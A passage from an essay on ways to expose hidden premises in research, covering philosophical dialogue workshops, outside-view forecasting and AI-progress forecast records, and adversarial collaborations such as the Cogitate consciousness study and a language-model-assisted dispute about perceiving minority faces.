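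Drawing on their experience with the Toolbox, Laursen and colleagues argue that dialogue helps teams detect differences in values but is less helpful for deciding what to do about them. Four teams took part in the first trial, in 2005 and 2006. Most members found it rewarding, but two likewise said that discussion revealed issues without helping to solve them. One team thought a practical, goal-directed effort could overcome philosophical differences anyway. The participants had already committed themselves to working across disciplines, and they gave their opinions to the people who had designed the exercise.

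*Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue* provides firmer data from 20 later workshops. It reports a significant increase in the number of views scientists held on philosophical questions relevant to their work. Some arrived with no opinion on a topic and adopted one during the workshop.

This is evidence of surfacing, because a scientist who has never considered whether research can be value-neutral may be relying on an answer without knowing it. But before-and-after scores can't show that the new opinions were sound or that the research improved. After two hours discussing a statement, someone may feel awkward about still having no opinion, or may adopt the view of the most persuasive person in the room. Reading and scoring a statement could also, by itself, prompt people to form a view. To separate these effects, researchers could have some teams score the statements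 twice without a dialogue in between. They could then follow all the teams for a year or two and record whether those that held the dialogue changed their study designs, and whether independent reviewers considered the changes improvements.

### Prompts written by an outsider

A Toolbox team discovers its premises largely through the contrast among its disciplines. One of the first four teams, for example, included a plant ecologist, an entomologist, a soil ecologist and a sociologist. *Employing Philosophical Dialogue in Collaborative Science* notes that scientists who collaborate within a discipline tend to share fundamental assumptions and may rarely discuss them. Members of a small field who tried the same exercise might all give a statement the same score and move on to one that divided them. If they wrote the statements themselves, they might also leave out the premises they all share.

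An outsider who understands the field's papers but trained elsewhere could write the statements instead. They would take the main conclusions from some papers and grant applications, ask Kilmann's question about each, and turn the answers into plain statements that a reader could reject. For depression research, a statistical geneticist might have written, "Some common genetic variants affect the risk of depression enough for a study of 300 people to detect them." Because people tend to agree with what they read, the outsider should write some statements in reverse, such as "A study of 300 people is too small to detect the effect of any common variant on depression."

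Members of the field and a separate group of outsiders would then score every statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A statement that averages 4.8 among members and 2.6 among outsiders should go to the top of the agenda, even though the members agree on it. A statement on which the members are evenly split can wait, since the field already knows about that dispute. For each statement at the top of the agenda, the members would write down their evidence, as in the key assumptions check, and the outsiders would say whether it persuaded them.

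Outsiders will sometimes score a statement low because they don't know the subject, and the members' evidence may change their minds. A member of the field should check the statements for factual mistakes before anyone scores them, but should not have the power to remove statements. A more serious risk is that the outsider comes from a discipline that shares the premise. A researcher looking for candidate genes for schizophrenia, for example, would probably not have found it odd to look for candidate genes for depression. Members should choose someone whose work does not depend on the premises they find most obvious, and they may need to ask people in several other disciplines for suggestions.

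## Forecasting records and the outside view

A team that can't find an outsider to question its premises can instead take the outside view, which starts from how similar past cases turned out. The comparison can reveal a premise nobody thought to write down, because real cases include outcomes the team left out of its plans. But someone has to decide which cases are similar, and forecasts of AI progress show how much that choice matters.

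### Kahneman's textbook

In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes the team he assembled to design the curriculum and write a textbook. After a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

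Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Every estimate, including Fox's own, relied on the hidden premise that the team would finish. Kahneman's question to Fox relied on it too. In the version quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, he asked how long it had taken the other teams "to complete their projects", and Fox had to begin by explaining that some of them hadn't. A question about the team's own plan would probably not have prompted that correction.

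Fox had known about the failures but had not connected them to his forecast. As with the students choosing a pilot, someone in the room already had the necessary information. A team without such a person would have to look up the record.

The comparison did not expose the team's assumption that the ministry would still want the book, because Kahneman had asked only how long the work took, not whether schools used the results. The team debated the warning for a few minutes and carried on. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the result a fluke, so the story illustrates the method but is poor evidence that it works.

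### Running the exercise

The members first write down their own forecasts, so that the record can't influence them. They then choose a reference class and find the full range of its outcomes, including abandoned cases. Next they judge whether their case is better or worse than typical and adjust the forecast, recording a reason for each adjustment. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a New York woman's height. The best first guess is the average for women in the city, but it should go up if her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

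Hidden premises are most likely to appear in the reasons forecasters record for their forecasts. Anyone whose forecast is far from the typical result for similar cases has to explain what makes the present case different, and others can then dispute that explanation.

Suppose Kahneman's team had accepted a 60% chance of finishing, then raised it to 95% because the work was going well. That raises the odds from 1.5 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is justified only if such good progress is about 13 times as common among teams that go on to finish as among teams that give up. Fox could have told them whether that was plausible. It probably wasn't, because all the teams he had in mind had once reached a similar stage.

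A simpler check is to ask whether people in the past cases would have given the same reason for adjusting the base rate. In the review of gene-environment studies of depression, only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings gave a significant result. A researcher with a new finding could have estimated a higher chance of replication because the gene seemed biologically relevant, but earlier researchers had chosen their genes for the same reason. A sample of 30,000 people would have been a real difference from the earlier studies, and discussing why it mattered would have led directly to the premise about effect sizes.

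### Large projects and political forecasts

Planners of large projects make errors similar to those of Kahneman's team. In 2006 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg reported that transport projects cost on average 20% to 45% more than their planners had estimated, depending on the type, and that the estimates had not improved in 30 years. If similar projects ran 45% over budget, a planner using the outside view would raise a £100 million budget to £145 million.

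That correction removes the average error if future projects resemble past ones, though any single project could still come in far above or below the new figure. The overruns show that the usual estimates are too low, but researchers would have to compare the corrected budgets with final costs to show that reference classes produce good estimates. Flyvbjerg also suspects that some planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. In those cases the outside view corrects the estimate without exposing a hidden premise, because the planners already knew the figure was too low.

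The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, provides better evidence. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, including the use of reference classes.

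The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year. The training takes little effort, but the gain is modest. A 10% improvement would reduce 0.18 to 0.162, roughly the score for saying 71.5% instead of 70%.

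In the fourth year, trained forecasters also marked which of the lessons they had used in explaining each forecast. Forecasts explained using reference classes tended to be more accurate, but this correlation may exist only because better forecasters used reference classes more often.

In the first year, another randomly chosen group learned to question assumptions, identify the main causes at work and consider the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group trained in probabilistic reasoning. This result is less noticed but more relevant to hidden premises, and it is encouraging for assumption checks, which had little other evidence of improving accuracy. But the tournament questions were about events a few months away, and the researchers did not record whether anyone discovered a premise they had been relying on.

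### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions about threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

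One aim was to get people to state beliefs that policy debates usually leave implicit. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director remarks that it is hard to find anyone in those debates who says "I'm starting from this point". In the tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Karger warns that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events. (FRI followed up the disagreement about AI in 2023.)

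Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

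| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But they were not independent, because a single mistaken premise about the speed of AI progress could have made all four forecasts wrong. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, though still much more surprising given the superforecasters' figures than the experts'.

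Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

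In both subjects, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This put them closer to the truth on climate technology and further from it on AI. The expectation that things change slowly is a premise about the subject, though it may have seemed to them like ordinary caution.

Across the tournament as a whole, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or a rule that continued the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which favoured both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the trend rule.

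The scores give little help in deciding whom to believe about the distant future, because people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts of AI since then

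The tournament's AI results fit those of an earlier contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and experts on the panel have also underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had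 only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five of them.

In mathematics the forecasts were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier survey of the panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems, each with a $1 million prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result formally. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

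Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Both groups also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, with 80% reliability. An Anthropic model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

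*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of its measurable predictions were too fast, with progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. But the scenario depended most on its prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, and that prediction was too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that the speedup had already reached the level the scenario had forecast for five months later.

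### What the written reasons revealed

When a score shows that a forecast was wrong, the forecaster's written reasons can show which premise was responsible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%.

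The forecasters did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. A few dozen people had explained their forecasts. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at these tasks might also be good at cyberattacks. Nobody could have inferred this assumption about company behavior from the 62% forecast alone.

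The forecasters also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Their reasons were less informative here. Of the 33 reasons given, 22 were vague about which revenue figure was meant, and some respondents said only that they were extrapolating previous trends, without saying which. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. An organiser who wants to surface premises should therefore ask each forecaster to name the trend, its starting point and its rate.

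Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, a year or two of scores could not settle a disagreement about the longer term.

### Choosing the reference class

A case belongs to many reference classes, and forecasts based on them can differ widely. Kahneman's team could have compared its project with other curriculum projects, other books by psychologists or other projects for the same ministry. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and no formula determines which class is right.

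The choice can matter even within one set of data. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether AI would continue the faster progress it had made since 2024 or return to its slower long-run trend. He often forecast something halfway between, but AI followed the faster trend. A compromise like that can be very inaccurate when growth compounds. Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every eight months over the long run but every four months recently. After two years the slow trend gives an eightfold increase and the fast one a 64-fold increase. Assuming a doubling every six months gives a 16-fold increase, a quarter of what the fast trend gives.

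For AGI, the possible reference classes differ even more. A forecaster could use past predictions of human-level AI, technologies that transformed the economy, recent AI benchmarks, or technologies that societies have held back. Each choice relies on a premise. For example, a class that contains only technologies somebody eventually built can't show how often people try and fail to build a technology, or decide not to build it. Kahneman's question to Fox had the same flaw, but Fox knew about the failures and could correct it. In a small field, everyone might choose the same flawed class without noticing.

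Defenders of the outside view can reasonably reply that Kahneman claims only that a properly chosen reference class will "give an indication of where the ballpark is". People who reject one class usually rely on another, such as the last few years of progress, without saying so. Once they name it, others can criticise the choice. Defenders can also point out that assuming slow change did well on the 2022 questions as a whole, and that anyone who abandoned that assumption whenever a technology seemed exciting would have done even worse on hydrogen and carbon capture.

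This is a convincing reason to write down the reference class, but a weaker reason to trust the resulting forecast, since predictions of slow change did well partly because so many of the questions were about things that change slowly. A field could have several people, including some outsiders, each choose a class before anyone calculates the probabilities. If one class gives a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years and another gives 70%, the premise to examine is whatever makes one class seem more suitable than the other.

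AI forecasting systems could make this much easier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference in performance between a team of the ten best systems and ten professional human forecasters. A field could ask such systems for forecasts from dozens of reference classes, though a system trained on the field's own writing may favour the same classes as its members. To find out how much depends on a premise, the field would also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a research programme is to succeed if the premise is false. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists the systems' ability to make conditional forecasts as an open question.

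## Adversarial collaborations between rival scientists

Scientists who disagree can argue about the evidence for years if each side judges it by its own standards. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree on how to judge the evidence before they see any data. Participants say this makes them notice assumptions in their own work, but they have less reason to question a premise both sides share.

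### How the protocol developed

The first explicit adversarial collaboration appears to date from 1988, according to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had got very different results on whether people work better towards goals they have helped to set. Their colleague Edwin Locke mediated, and the three designed experiments to find out why. Much of the disagreement came from how the two teams had assigned goals. Latham's team had explained the reasons for them, whereas Erez's had simply told people what to do.

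Kahneman did not know of that work when he developed his own version. He had learned from arguing with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect how hard it is to settle a dispute by experiment. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit".

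Kahneman's explanation is that scientists reason forwards from their theory before an experiment, and struggle to think of an extra assumption that would let the theory survive an unwelcome result. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to that assumption. This frustrates anyone who wants a quick verdict, but it can surface a premise, because the losing side has to state an assumption it had not mentioned before. For example, Kahneman had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they failed to do. Kahneman answered that such regret is wistful and not intense, and the three tested that claim together. They found that everyone had been wrong, because the regret was mostly wistful but could be intense.

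His next collaboration, with Ralph Hertwig, was less friendly, and both men badly wanted to win. They disagreed about whether a common error, judging that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, disappears when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Under their 2001 protocol, written with their arbiter Barbara Mellers, the arbiter is responsible for keeping records, since adversaries may later argue about what exactly they predicted. Both sides must also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results.

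Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues have since argued for making the method routine. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), they point out that behavioural scientists have great freedom in how they measure a concept and can pick a measure that protects their theory. They want journals to build adversarial collaboration into peer review.

In the present form of the procedure, the two sides first agree on what they disagree about. They then design a test together and record what each possible result would mean for each side. An arbiter whom both trust keeps the record, settles arguments about the design and sometimes analyses the data. Everyone commits to publishing the results, whatever they are.

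Writing down what a null result would mean may be the step most likely to expose a shared premise. Suppose the two imaginary camps of depression researchers, who disagreed over whether the serotonin transporter gene mattered only under stress, had run a joint study. To agree on what a null result would mean, they would have had to ask how small an effect the study could detect, and that would have led them to the assumption about effect sizes that both camps relied on. They could still have missed it if they had discussed only which camp a positive result would support.

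### What participants report

Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough.

Some of these participants were probably judging the results in their own favour, since it would be surprising if no one in 13 disputes had lost. But many of the results really were mixed. Three respondents, who had served as arbiters and had less at stake, also reported that each side tended to be right in some contexts and wrong in others. A recent collaboration on White Americans' implicit racial attitudes ended similarly. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026)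 reports results that allow both optimistic and pessimistic interpretations, though the collaborators agreed on what to study next.

The survey almost certainly makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, including the participants in one project that had broken down, but everyone who replied came from a project that had produced a publication or was close to one. Of the 29 respondents, 27 say they would do it again, but that is little evidence of what the experience was like for people whose collaborations collapsed. Isch and colleagues also suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories are especially reluctant to take part, in which case the method is rarely used to test the theories most likely to fail.

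One participant said that having to justify every choice made it possible to notice choices "that may be seen as arbitrary by another team". Another team found that it had contradicted an existing model partly because of one of its own decisions about how to analyse the data. Arbiters could see how each team would have designed the study alone, and how those designs would have led to confident but contradictory conclusions. Many participants became more sceptical of behavioural science in general, which Isch and colleagues attribute to seeing the unstated assumptions behind research designs.

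This evidence is self-reported, and nobody counted the assumptions or checked how much they mattered. It is still plausible, because an adversary has a strong motive to find a weak assumption. Kahneman thinks theorists unknowingly favour experiments likely to support their theories, and that an opponent corrects this by pushing for experiments likely to embarrass them.

Stephen Ceci and his colleagues, in American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), recommend adversarial collaboration partly because it produces severe tests, which are designed to find a claim's flaws. In a passage Mayo quotes in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, they argue that people should trust the conclusions more because each side wants to test the other's predictions severely. But neither side has that incentive to test a premise that supports both of their theories.

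### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far, run by the Cogitate Consortium, compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important.

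Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness worked out the predictions with neutral researchers. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions...*, two years before the main results appeared in *Nature*. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 256 people saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images faced left, right or forward. In each block of trials, participants watched for two particular images, such as one face and one object, so only some categories were relevant to the task. The researchers recorded brain activity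 with functional MRI in 120 people and with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Mostly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions revealed the category, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
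| What happens while the image stays on screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, while none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts at the predicted times |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither prediction |

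The missing burst at the end was the most serious problem for GNWT, because the participants' experience clearly changed when the image vanished and the same method found bursts in other parts of the brain. The most serious problem for IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony. IIT passed the test of duration, but few electrodes tracked duration, and activity at the back of the brain stopped representing which way a face was turned while the person could still see it.

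The consortium gave no verdict and let the supporters of each theory add their own interpretation. IIT's supporters counted the first two predictions as confirmed. They suggested that the third might have failed because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, or because the synchrony occurs at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The electrode complaint is reasonable, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. The frequency suggestion looks more like Kahneman's 15 IQ points, but it is at least a new, testable claim. GNWT's supporters also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

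PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a sometimes acrimonious debate that reached a low point in 2023. That year, after the consortium had announced its first results, more than 100 outside researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The signatories rejected the premise that IIT was worth testing, which both sides had accepted by taking part in the collaboration. After the Nature paper came out, Snyder, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial collaborations*, a one-page comment in the same journal, that all theories must face critical evaluation. By that principle, a joint test does not protect a theory from other kinds of criticism.

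### What the two theories had in common

The experiment tested where and when each theory predicts brain activity, not the central idea of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues say that integrated information and the global workspace would be difficult to test directly. Both sides thus relied on the premise that these predictions fairly represented the theories, but a theorist whose prediction fails can give up the predicted brain region and keep the theory.

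Every image was also easy to see, so the design can't separate the activity that makes someone conscious of a face from the activity that merely processes it. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to discover what consciousness is in the brain, and that a failure under such clear conditions is hard to dismiss. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but it lends less support to IIT's success on duration, since unconscious processing might also last as long as the image.

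Both sides needed to assume that people were conscious even of the images that didn't matter to their task. The team did test this assumption, and confirmed it with a surprise memory test in a separate experiment. So rivals can test a premise they share, provided somebody writes it down and thinks it might be wrong.

The third prediction may have accidentally tested another shared premise. Proponents of both theories expected communicating brain areas to synchronise their rhythms in a way the planned measure could detect, and both predictions failed. The researchers then tried a different measure, which looks for signals whose strength rises and falls together. With the implanted electrodes, they found connections to the prefrontal cortex at the time GNWT predicted, while the connections IIT predicted were again too brief. Because they chose this measure after the first had failed, the result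 is only suggestive, but the original predictions may have failed partly because a premise about measurement was wrong. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* likewise argues that the project's more consequential lesson is about measurements, not theories.

When both sides of a dispute turn out to be wrong, they should become more suspicious of the premises they share. Suppose they are 90% sure of a shared premise, and the chance that both predictions fail is 20% if the premise is true and 80% if it is false. If both fail, their confidence in the premise should fall to 0.9 × 0.2/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%. If one side's prediction succeeds, their confidence should rise to about 97%, even though nobody set out to test the premise.

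Both sides in an adversarial collaboration may make wrong predictions fairly often. Kahneman says this happened in all three of the experimental collaborations he took part in. He came to think it was a good outcome, because neither adversary is likely to concede and the failures help expose the weaknesses of both theories. This outcome would be even more useful if the adversaries then listed what their wrong predictions had in common.

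Testing the same theories again may not be enough. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. Animal studies can record individual neurons, which could settle some complaints about measurement. But the experiments still compare only two theories, and one review has counted more than 200. Some of the others make the same predictions about the prefrontal cortex or the back of the brain, so the results may count for or against them too. A theory that rejects a premise the two share would need its own experiment.

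### Language models and a dispute about faces

Another recent collaboration used language models to help with the early stages. It began with a 2022 study by Rasha Kardosh and her colleagues, in which White Americans looked at displays of Black and White faces and estimated the proportion of each. They overestimated whichever group was in the minority, but more so when that group was Black. Kardosh's team concluded that knowing Black people are a minority in society made their faces more noticeable.

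Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) offered a simpler explanation in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, which was that darker faces stood out more because the background was white. When they repeated the experiment with both white and black backgrounds, the pattern depended on the background. They got similar results with light and dark grey circles, which have no social meaning.

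In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought the two camps together. Language models extracted and organised the competing claims and drafted some experiments. The researchers then refined the drafts into two preregistered studies that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. This was a sensible way to separate the explanations, because if only brightness matters, a person's community should make no difference.

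People overestimated minorities in the displays, and did so more when the same group was a minority where they lived. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. This outcome was better than most of the participants surveyed by Isch and colleagues described, but it comes from a single project whose participants had agreed to cooperate.

The study can't show that the language models helped. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of resolving a dispute. The two camps might have found the same experiment without the models. A proper evaluation would use a language model in half of a few dozen disputes, then compare the two halves on how many disputes reached a joint test, how long that took and how far the two sides' confidence converged.

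Gayet's team had described the overestimation of small groups as well established, and both camps treated people's estimates as a guide to how they perceived or remembered the faces. But outsiders had already proposed another explanation for overestimates in surveys. In 2025 Brian Guay and three colleagues argued that people unsure of an answer shift it towards what they expect. Someone who has the impression that a group makes up 10% of the population, but expects such groups to make up about 30%, might say 15%. The error would then arise when the person chooses a number, not when they look at other people.

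Two members of the collaboration, Kardosh and Sklar, answered this argument in a separate article, *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026). They point out that when they showed people displays with 45% Black faces, the average estimate was above 50%. Shifting estimates towards the expected size of a minority couldn't produce that average, because a minority can't exceed half. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both processes probably contribute to the overestimates.

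Partly by luck, the joint experiments also gave the two camps useful evidence about a premise they shared, because the results bear on the outsiders' explanation. People presumably expect a group that is small in their own community to be small elsewhere, so shifting towards that expectation should have lowered their estimates, but their estimates were higher. Guay and his colleagues were not among the authors, however, and they might have proposed a more demanding test or disputed that reasoning.

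A language model that extracts competing claims will leave out anything both sides accept. Researchers might improve on luck by asking it instead to list what has to be true for either side to be right, then search other fields for anyone who disagrees. Mellers and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well a model would do this, but trying it would take little effort.

A more automated system has the same limitation. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), language models represent rival theories, propose experiments and criticise one another's interpretations. Each round starts by calculating where the theories' predictions diverge, so nothing directs the system to examine where they all agree. The system would still be convenient for studying the problem, because its data come from a simulated mind whose workings the researchers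 know. They could build one that violates an assumption made by every theory in the debate and measure how often the language models detect this.

### Adding someone who rejects the premise

Rivals can easily make a few changes to these collaborations. Before designing the experiment, each side could list the assumptions its prediction depends on, and the arbiter could mark those that appear on both lists. For each shared assumption, the two sides would either add a check, like Cogitate's surprise memory test, or write down why they think it is safe to go without one. The arbiter should come from outside the field, so that they can add assumptions both sides find too obvious to list.

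A better but more expensive change is to recruit a third adversary who denies something the first two accept. Like the other two, this person would have to say what they expect the experiment to show and what result would change their mind. In the dispute about faces, Guay could have filled this role.

McQueen and Müller designed a version of the method for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. It needs only one theory, with one advocate and one critic. The advocate and critic first agree on the weak points and on what sort of argument would change their minds. The critic must then state the strongest version of the theory and practise defending it, while the advocate corrects any misunderstandings. This resembles an ideological Turing test with the opponent as coach. The critic develops objections only after this step, and the advocate tries to answer them using ideas the theory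 already contains.

The collaboration succeeds if the advocate admits that the theory needs something new or the critic admits that a new, non-obvious argument has saved it, so neither has to abandon their position. McQueen and Müller tried this on each other's theories. McQueen had helped develop a proposal that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states, and Müller asked whether it was still as easy to test as its supporters claimed. With a neutral mediator, they worked through the smallest example they could build and found that the proposal needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms.

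A field could use this procedure on a premise that all its members hold, with a member as advocate and an outsider as critic. It would need to change the rule in McQueen and Müller's template that the pair has nothing worth publishing if the advocate can answer every objection easily. For a shared premise, that would be a valuable result. Leaving it unpublished would mislead readers, who would see only the examined premises that were in trouble or needed a clever defence.

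There is also little evidence about how well the procedure works, since McQueen and Müller are describing their own experience. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* introduces another approach, the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to use forecasts for questions that experiments can't yet answer. With either approach, the outsider needs to hold a definite contrary view, since Isch and colleagues' participants thought the method worked best on a genuine, well-defined disagreement.

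## What surveys and structured disputes show about AI researchers' premises

Before a field recruits an outsider to reject one of its premises, it should check that its members hold that premise. There is little evidence about which premises alignment researchers hold. Surveys of AI researchers tend to include few people who work on alignment, and their questions are often about when AGI will arrive, which doesn't show whether respondents think anyone could prevent it or should want it. The best evidence comes from a dispute about AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in 2023, though the most relevant figures come from a questionnaire that one of the participants suggested.

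### Do alignment researchers hold these premises?

Learning which premises AI researchers hold requires asking them, because people with different premises can do the same work. Critics sometimes infer the field's premises from its work instead. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which questions the long-term value of general intelligence, objects that the alignment framing "assumes that AGI is desirable in principle". But someone could think AGI is a terrible idea, expect companies to build it anyway, and work on alignment to limit the damage. Someone else could put the chance of AGI at only 30% and still consider the work worthwhile.

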